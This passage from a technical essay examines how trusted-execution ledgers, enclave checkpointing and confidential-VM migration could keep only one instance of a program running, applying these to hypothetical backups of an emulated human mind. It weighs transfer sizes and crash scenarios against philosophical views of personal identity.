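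This works because any two majorities overlap. With three record keepers, A and B each need two signatures for their own entry 8, so at least one record keeper would have to sign both, and a correct one refuses. During a partition, only the side with two record keepers can continue. If A and B are both cut off from the majority, neither can start the wallet.

### ROTE, Nimble and the cost of a majority

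ROTE, the shared counter service, needs f + 2u + 1 SGX machines to tolerate f compromised processors and u unreachable ones, so four machines can tolerate one of each. An update takes a millisecond or two on a local network. ROTE stores counters rather than names, so a developer would have to tie each counter value to one machine to use it as a record of the current holder.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a service that is closer to the wallet's ledger. Its record keepers, called endorsers, run inside SGX enclaves or SEV-SNP virtual machines. Each endorser keeps the latest entry of every ledger in protected memory and signs a new entry only if it has the next number. To read the latest entry, a program sends a random number, which the endorsers include in their signatures so that the host can't replay an old answer. If a program gets no confirmation that its claim arrived,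 it can send the claim again, because the ledger will accept it at most once.

Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in separate parts of Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the service could survive the loss of one. The delay depended mostly on where Nimble stored the full ledgers:

| Record keeper | Failures it tolerates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One HSM | None | One exchange with the device |
| ROTE | f compromised and u unreachable machines out of f + 2u + 1 | About 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network |
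| Nimble with storage in memory | One endorser out of three, but no storage failure | Typically under 2.5 milliseconds |
| Nimble with replicated Azure storage | One endorser out of three, as well as storage failures | Typically 30 to 40 milliseconds to add an entry, and occasionally up to 2 seconds |

Nimble's fastest results come from a storage system with no backup. Angel and colleagues suggest replacing it with an existing replicated one, which would probably add some delay. The safer version's delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds is acceptable for a migration, because the wallet needs only one new ledger entry per move. The delay matters much more if the wallet has to check the ledger before every payment.

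Record keepers also fail and need replacing. Endorsers lose their memory when they crash, so Nimble treats a restarted endorser as a new one and replaces the whole group. This replacement is itself a move that must not create a duplicate:

1. A majority of the old endorsers sign their final state and the names of their successors, then erase their signing keys.
2. The new endorsers receive the latest state of every ledger.
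3. They begin work only after checking that a majority of the old group has stepped down and that none of its entries are missing.

If the program managing the replacement crashes, another can continue from its saved records. Nimble can't process requests during the replacement, which took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. Angel and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the core protocol never accepts conflicting histories.

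According to Angel and colleagues, ROTE doesn't support restarting or replacing its machines. The alternative is to run a complete replication protocol inside enclaves. Dinis describes one such system, TEEMS, which allows for replicas that restart with old data. It performs as well as protocols that tolerate only crashes, with 1.25 to 55 times the throughput of protocols designed for arbitrary misbehaviour. Angel and colleagues count 11,000 lines of trusted code in TEEMS and 55,500 in CCF, another replicated enclave system, compared with 2,300 in Nimble. Nimble's small size matters as much as its speed because anyone who relies on the record has to trust that code.

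Permanent loss is still possible with a majority vote. Angel and colleagues acknowledge that if Nimble loses most of its endorsers, it has to give up either safety or availability. An operator could start a new group from the stored ledgers, but a hostile operator could leave out entry 8 and let A claim the wallet again. The group must also be protected from the attacks on memory hardware, which Nimble's threat model excludes. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could present fake endorsers as genuine successors and take over the ledger.

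Brandenburger and colleagues avoid extra record keepers by having each of the program's clients keep a small record of what it has seen. The program can then move between machines without a hardware counter. Their protected database achieved 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same database in SGX without this protection. The method detects forks but doesn't prevent them. A hostile host can show one copy of a wallet to Ann and another to Bob for as long as it keeps them apart. They discover the fork only if they compare their records or the host lets them use the same copy again.

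None of these records can let a stopped source resume in TDX today, because A's module accepts only an abort token from B. Intel would have to change the module so that both machines require proof from the ledger before they run the TD. A developer could instead make the wallet's own code check the ledger before each payment. That would stop a second wallet from spending money, but it wouldn't stop that wallet from running.

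## Checkpointing and backing up a digital mind

A ledger can determine which of two machines may run a program, but it can't recover a program whose only machine has been destroyed. Recovery requires a checkpoint, which is a copy of the program's state saved beforehand. Because the original program may still be running, a checkpoint creates the risk of duplication that the at-most-one rule is meant to prevent.

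The risk is greatest for a digital mind, but none exists yet, so everything about backing one up is hypothetical. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. But they used brain scans only to set how many neurons each small region of the model has and how strongly the regions connect. The program draws the individual synapses at random and never changes them, so the model has no particular person's memories and can't form new ones.

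*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Backing up an emulated mind therefore means saving its working state, not just a record of what it has said and done.

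### Why keep backups and forbid copies

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaves as the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, list back-up copies and "digital immortality" among its possible benefits, if emulation is affordable and people can settle their concerns about identity. They don't try to settle those concerns, and the workshop that led to their report set aside identity and ethics.

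They also expect that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact and profound effects on society, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1994 that employers would copy productive minds until wages fell towards the cost of running one more copy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later argued that "one person, one vote" breaks down if a voter can make a thousand copies of herself before an election. Copying could also harm the individual, because whoever holds a usable copy of a mind can question it, threaten it or put it to work, and the original may never find out.

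These reasons for a rule against copies all concern running minds, since a checkpoint on a disk doesn't vote, work or suffer. The rule can therefore permit any number of encrypted backups, as long as none of them can start while the mind is running.

### A stored copy has no source to ask

In a TDX migration, the source machine stops the program and sends the destination machine proof that it has done so. But a checkpoint may be months old when somebody needs it, and the machine that made it may no longer exist. In that case, the source can neither stop the program nor prove that it has stopped.

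Intel's TDX migration doesn't support image snapshots. In the September 2025 version of its specification, Intel describes a snapshot as a case where the destination needn't be running during the export, the source needn't be running during the import, and the image may stay in storage for an indeterminate time. Intel says it excludes snapshots because they have additional security requirements, which the specification neither lists nor addresses. Cold migration can't replace a snapshot because it, too, requires both platforms to be running.

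Some of the missing requirements can be guessed from how TDX migration works. Each forward key lasts for only one session, so a recording of the exported memory normally becomes unreadable afterwards. The source must also stay stopped after the start token, which is fine for a move but means that every backup would end the running mind. A snapshot service would have to keep a key for years and let the source keep running, while preventing the stored image from starting until the source was gone.

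Intel mentions that the TD could instead restore itself from hibernation. The operating system inside it would write its memory to an encrypted disk, much as a laptop does, and load it into a new TD later. The TDX Module would treat this as an ordinary new TD, so none of the module's tokens would apply. The at-most-one rule would then depend entirely on who controlled the disk's encryption key.

### CTR and its key service

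Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022), in *CTR*, give control of such a key to an outside service. They designed their system for enclaves inside ordinary programs and built a version for SGX. It works with CRIU, an open-source Linux tool that saves a running program to a file and restarts it later. A complete cycle runs like this:

1. CRIU freezes the program. Interrupts force every thread out of the enclave, and the processor saves the threads' registers inside it.
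2. CRIU calls a library in the enclave. The library encrypts the enclave's data, heap, stack and saved registers under a 256-bit key and writes the result to ordinary memory.
3. The enclave and the key service attest each other, and the enclave sends the key to the service.
4. CRIU destroys the enclave and saves the whole program, including the encrypted state.
5. Later, CRIU rebuilds the program on a suitable machine and starts a fresh enclave with the same code.
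6. The new enclave attests itself to the service and receives the key. It overwrites its own memory with the saved state and continues from the point where the old enclave stopped.

In Gu and colleagues' design, the source enclave sends the key directly to the destination enclave, so both have to be running. The key service removes that requirement and also lets a program return to the same machine after a restart, for example to install a firmware update.

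To prevent duplicates, CTR requires the enclave to block itself from resuming before it releases the encrypted state, and requires the service to give each key to only one destination. The limit on keys prevents both forks and rollbacks.

Both rules have weak points. In the SGX version, flags in the untrusted part of the program keep the paused threads outside the enclave, and a hostile host can change those flags. To prevent this from restarting the threads, code inside the enclave would have to block new calls and overwrite the threads' saved positions, so that a resumed thread crashes. Nakatsuka and colleagues write that the enclave "could" do this, so it is unclear whether their prototype does. They call the key service a relatively simple helper and suggest running it in another enclave. But an enclave that restarts from old data could lose its record of having already released a key,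 so the service needs its own protection against rollback.

Before a restored enclave resumes, CTR's library also calls a function written by the developer, which can inspect the whole restored state and refuse to continue. Nakatsuka and colleagues suggest using this function to limit the number of moves, by keeping a counter in the enclave's memory. But the counter is part of the checkpoint, so restoring an older checkpoint would also restore an older count. The limit works only if the service never releases an old key again.

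The team tested CTR on a virtual machine with four virtual processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Saving a program with a 1 GB enclave took 0.95 seconds and restoring it took 2.55 seconds, including 1.91 seconds to create the new enclave. Saving and restoring the enclave's contents took 0.7 seconds with OpenSSL, which uses the processor's encryption instructions, and nearly 33 seconds with mbedTLS. In another test, a small bank database in a 64 MB enclave slowed from about 1,300 to 750 transactions per second and recovered after about 1.4 seconds. The researchers kept the saved files in memory, so the figures exclude disk time.

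Save and restore times both grew in proportion to the enclave's size. If that continued up to 512 GB, saving would take about 8 minutes and restoring about 22. Nakatsuka and colleagues expect that using several threads would shorten these times.

A CTR checkpoint normally ends the source, so it is a move with a long pause. To back up a program that keeps running, the developer has to let the source resume, which Nakatsuka and colleagues call "forking" the enclave. The service then holds the key to a second runnable copy, and their design has no step that checks whether the original is still running.

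### Releasing each key once

A backup scheme for a digital mind needs that check. One way to add it is to combine CTR's key service with a record of the current holder, such as a Nimble ledger. The scheme below is a sketch, not an existing product.

The record gives a number to every running instance and every checkpoint. Suppose instance 7 of the mind runs on machine A. It saves checkpoint 14 as follows:

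1. The mind's software pauses briefly and encrypts the state, together with the number 14, under a new random key.
2. The host stores the file in several places.
3. Instance 7 sends the record the key, the number and a hash of the file.
4. The record checks that instance 7 is the current holder and that the previous checkpoint was number 13. It stores the new key and then deletes the old one.

To restore the mind on machine B:

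1. A fresh copy of the software on B attests itself and requests the latest checkpoint.
2. The record asks for evidence that instance 7 has stopped.
3. In a single step, the record retires instance 7, registers the software on B as instance 8 and marks checkpoint 14 as used.
4. The record sends the key to instance 8 alone. Instance 8 checks the file's number and hash, decrypts it and starts.

Deleting key 13 prevents the host from restoring an older version of the mind. The record notes that it is releasing instance 8's key before sending it. If it sent the key first and crashed before making the note, it might later send the key to another machine. With the note made first, a crash can still leave instance 8 waiting for its key, but the record can safely send the key to that instance again.

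Releasing each key only once risks losing the mind if B also fails. Suppose instance 8 runs for ten minutes and crashes before saving checkpoint 15. A strict record would never release key 14 again, so the mind could not be restored. A more lenient record would release it again on evidence that instance 8 had stopped. Two instances would never overlap, but a hostile operator could repeatedly crash the mind, restore the same checkpoint and try a different argument or threat until one worked. The mind would remember none of the earlier attempts.

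Saving a new checkpoint as soon as instance 8 starts wouldn't prevent this, because it would contain the same state as checkpoint 14. The record can't distinguish a deliberate crash from an accident, but it can count restorations and could require an independent person's approval after, say, the second one from the same state.

Deleting old keys can also make it impossible to restore the mind to a state from before it was damaged. If a software fault had been damaging the mind for a week, the latest checkpoint would contain the damage. Keeping a few older keys under stricter conditions may be wise, but somebody who met or evaded those conditions could then roll the mind back on purpose.

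The hardest part is proving that the old instance has stopped. A working machine can sign a statement that it has stopped an instance, but a dead machine can't, and one that doesn't respond may still be running. The most dependable evidence is physical. Someone independent of the operator can cut the power to A, which destroys the contents of its protected memory. Engineers who run server clusters call this fencing and often do it with a remotely controlled power switch. The switch then becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a false report from it would allow a duplicate. Fencing can't prevent duplication if the operator has already extracted the mind's memory in readable form.

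### A crash 40 minutes after the last checkpoint

Suppose the mind saves a checkpoint every hour. It saves checkpoint 14 at 12:00, and at 12:40 machine A stops responding. Loading the checkpoint on B takes ten minutes. The outcome depends on what happened to A and on whether the record insists on evidence:

| What happened to A | The record waits for evidence | The record releases the key at 12:50 without evidence |
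|---|---|---|
| A lost power at 12:40. | B starts the mind ten minutes after someone confirms the power loss. The mind loses 40 minutes. | B starts the mind at 13:00. The mind loses 40 minutes. |
| A lost only its network link, which returns at 14:00. | The mind continues on A and loses nothing. | B starts a second mind at 13:00 while the first is still running on A. |

If A lost power, everything the mind learned, felt or decided between 12:00 and 12:40 is gone, but the effects on other people remain. For example, a friend would remember the mind's 12:20 promise to help, but the restored mind wouldn't. A message log outside A would let the restored mind read what it had said, though it still wouldn't remember saying it. With hourly checkpoints and crashes at random times, the average loss is about 30 minutes. The maximum is slightly more than an hour, because a crash can interrupt a checkpoint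 before the record accepts it.

In principle, software could recover the missing time. If a log contained every input that A received after 12:00, B could start from checkpoint 14 and rerun the same 40 minutes. B would reach the same state only if the emulator repeated every calculation exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow. Thousands of processors could introduce such differences by adding up their results in a slightly different order.

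If A lost only its link and the record didn't wait, the two minds share all their memories up to 12:00. By 14:00, the mind on A has lived through two more hours and the mind on B through one. Each now has memories that exist nowhere else, and shutting it down would destroy them. The record has retired instance 7, so it will reject A's next checkpoint. The mind on A can keep running, but without a backup.

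The mind's software could instead pause itself whenever it lost contact with the record, as a program does when its lease expires, though this depends on a clock that the host can't slow down. A would then hold a frozen mind instead of a second running one. If the link returned before the record released the key, the mind could resume on A with nothing lost. If the link returned later, the memories from after 12:00 would still be intact on A, but the at-most-one rule would forbid anyone to run the copy that holds them.

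### State sizes and transfer times

Ten minutes is an optimistic loading time for something as large as a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory for several levels of detail. At their level for spiking neural networks, each of 10^15 connections takes 8 bytes, which makes 8,000 terabytes (TB), or 6.4 × 10^16 bits. Each node in Feng and colleagues' supercomputer has network connections with a combined speed of 1.6 terabits per second. At that speed, the transfer takes

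6.4 × 10^16 bits / 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second = 40,000 seconds,

or about 11 hours. The same calculation for other levels and for a slower link gives:

| Level of detail | Memory | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1.6 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 8,000 TB | 7.4 days | 11 hours |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10,000 TB | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
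| Chemical substances in each part of a neuron | 1,000,000 TB | 2.5 years | 58 days |

These times assume that the link runs at full capacity throughout. The number of synapses is also uncertain. With Feng and colleagues' figure of 100 trillion, still at 8 bytes each, the size in the first row would fall to 800 TB and the faster transfer would take 67 minutes.

Their own simulation needs at least 4,608 nodes, with about 2,650 TB of memory in total. It saves memory by not storing its synapses, which are random and fixed, so the program can regenerate them from a seed whenever a neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use in a smaller test to about 22% of the original. An emulated person's synapses would contain what that person had learned, so they couldn't be regenerated from a seed, and every checkpoint would have to include them.

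A mind that runs on thousands of nodes can use thousands of links at once. If every node sent its full 576 GB to a matching node over its own 1.6-terabit connection, the transfer would take 2.9 seconds, however many nodes there were. This might work within one data centre if a second cluster of the same size were available. Moving the mind to another city over a few shared links would still take hours or days.

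Saving 8,000 TB every hour would take a steady 17.8 terabits per second, or twelve of the 1.6-terabit connections. Saving only the changes could take far less bandwidth. If 1% of the state changed in an hour, the software would send 80 TB, which takes under seven minutes over one connection. A restoration would then need the last full copy and every later set of changes, so the record's hash would have to cover them all.

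Every node also has to save its state as of the same moment. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, signals between processes have an average delay of about 76 time steps and a maximum of 354, so many signals are in transit at any moment. A checkpoint that left them out would restore a brain in which neurons had fired but their signals never arrived. Evidence that the old instance has stopped must also cover every node, since nobody knows how much of an emulation can be missing before it no longer contains a mind.

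A digital mind running on a large cluster would need frequent checkpoints, because large clusters fail often. If each node failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 4,608 nodes would have a failure about every nine and a half hours.

### Saving what is in the accelerators

Feng and colleagues used ordinary processors, but other large brain simulations run on graphics processors (GPUs). Zanichelli and colleagues cite a human-scale model that used 14,000 of them. A GPU can work with a confidential virtual machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing confidential workloads, reports that a program's working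 data stays in GPU memory while the program runs. An image of the virtual machine's own memory could therefore miss most of the mind.

This complicates a TDX move, because the host has to detach accelerators before the pause, and Intel's list of what migrates includes the TD's memory and processor state but not the contents of attached devices. The host would have to warn the TD, and the mind's software would need enough time and space to copy the GPU's contents into the TD's memory. With TDX Connect, the host also can't use post-copy to send part of the mind later. Moving 8,000 TB over a single 1.6-terabit connection with the emulation stopped would take 11 hours.

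In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that checkpointing in confidential mode fails with the message "operation not supported". Respondents who appear to be NVIDIA staff confirm that neither checkpointing nor live migration works in that mode. One explains that a malicious infrastructure owner could migrate a customer's data to their own machine, and adds that NVIDIA is investigating the feature. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* also rules out live migration for workloads with GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct use of a GPU.

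Detaching a GPU erases its contents. NVIDIA (2025) warns in an operations guide that when the driver shuts down the GPU in confidential mode, their shared keys are lost. The GPU must then reset and wipe itself before it accepts a new session. The wipe helps enforce the at-most-one rule by removing the copy on the source machine, but any state that the program hasn't already copied out is lost.

A program can still save its own data. According to NVIDIA, most ordinary copies from GPU memory to the processor's memory work in confidential mode. An emulator could stop at the end of a time step, wait for the GPU to finish, copy out the state and encrypt it. Its developers would have to write this code themselves, and the code would become part of the trusted computing base, with access to the whole mind.

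### Whether the restored mind is the same person

At best, these mechanisms guarantee that only one instance runs. Philosophers disagree about whether that instance is the person who was running on machine A, and their answers affect how long the record should wait for evidence.

Some people tie a person's identity to a particular body. On a strict version of this view, a mind that leaves machine A ends there, however perfect the handover, and the mind on machine B is a new person with the old one's memories. Keeping A running would matter most, because restoring a backup or starting a duplicate would create a new person without saving the old one. A backup might still be worth having for the sake of the mind's family or its unfinished work, but the mind on A would have no selfish reason to want one.

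Zanichelli and colleagues report an argument from the debate about emulation that people's motor skills fit the limbs they learned them with, and that hormones constantly shape their moods. A faithful emulation may therefore need to simulate the original body, and a checkpoint would then have to include that simulation. The opposing argument is that identity lies in long-term memories and personality, which the brain stores, and that moods are passing. If that is right, a mind might be able to restart from a checkpoint that leaves out the signals in transit, as if waking from a deep sleep.

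If a person lasts only as long as their stream of experience is unbroken, even the short pause in a live migration could be fatal. But dreamless sleep seems to break the stream too, and few people fear it.

On the best-known alternative, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues wherever their memories, intentions and character continue. A move preserves the person, because the mind on B begins exactly where the mind on A stopped. A restoration seems to preserve the person too, with a memory gap like the amnesia some sedatives cause.

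Derek Parfit found that gap more troubling. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered sleeping pills that leave people awake for a while but erase their memory of that time. Someone still awake after taking one is on a branch that will soon end, because the person who wakes up the next day continues from an earlier moment. The mind on A is in the same position at 12:39, because its checkpoint dates from 12:00 and no later mind will remember what it is thinking now. The backup that looked like survival with a short gap at 12:00 may now look more like dying while a slightly younger twin lives on. A shorter interval leaves less to lose, so a mind that shares this worry has reason to want a checkpoint every minute instead of every hour.

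Duplicates are a harder problem for the psychological view. If the minds on A and B both continue from 12:00, they can't both be the original person, because they are two people and the original was one. Bernard Williams used this kind of argument in the 1950s to deny that memory and character are enough to make someone the same person. Some defenders of the view reply that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. If so, starting a duplicate on B could end the person on A even if nobody touched A. It would be worth losing 40 minutes, or waiting for years, to avoid that.

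Robert Nozick proposed that the person is whoever continues the original most closely. Under this view, the mind on A would remain the original because it has the complete history, and the mind on B would be somebody new. But if A had lost power, the same mind on B would be the original. The mind on B could not tell whether it was the original until somebody found out what had happened to A.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is having someone continue one's psychology, not being identical to that person. Two people can do this as well as one, so being duplicated is far less bad than dying. On this view, losing a mind permanently is a worse mistake than duplicating it, and a record should eventually release the key if years pass without evidence. The social objections to copies would still apply, but they would have to outweigh the loss of a life.

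In the first days after a crash, waiting is compatible with all these views. The stored mind doesn't experience the delay, although its friends do, and it can still be started later as long as the file, the key and the record survive. A duplicate, by contrast, can't be undone without ending somebody. If evidence may never arrive, for instance because nobody can reach the building where A stood, Parfit's view supports setting a deadline, while the condition against branching supports waiting indefinitely.

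The mind could make this choice in advance by leaving an instruction with the record, such as to release the key after two years without evidence. This would deliberately weaken the at-most-one rule, and a duplicate would affect everyone who relies on there being only one of the mind, including its bank and its family. The mind therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide.
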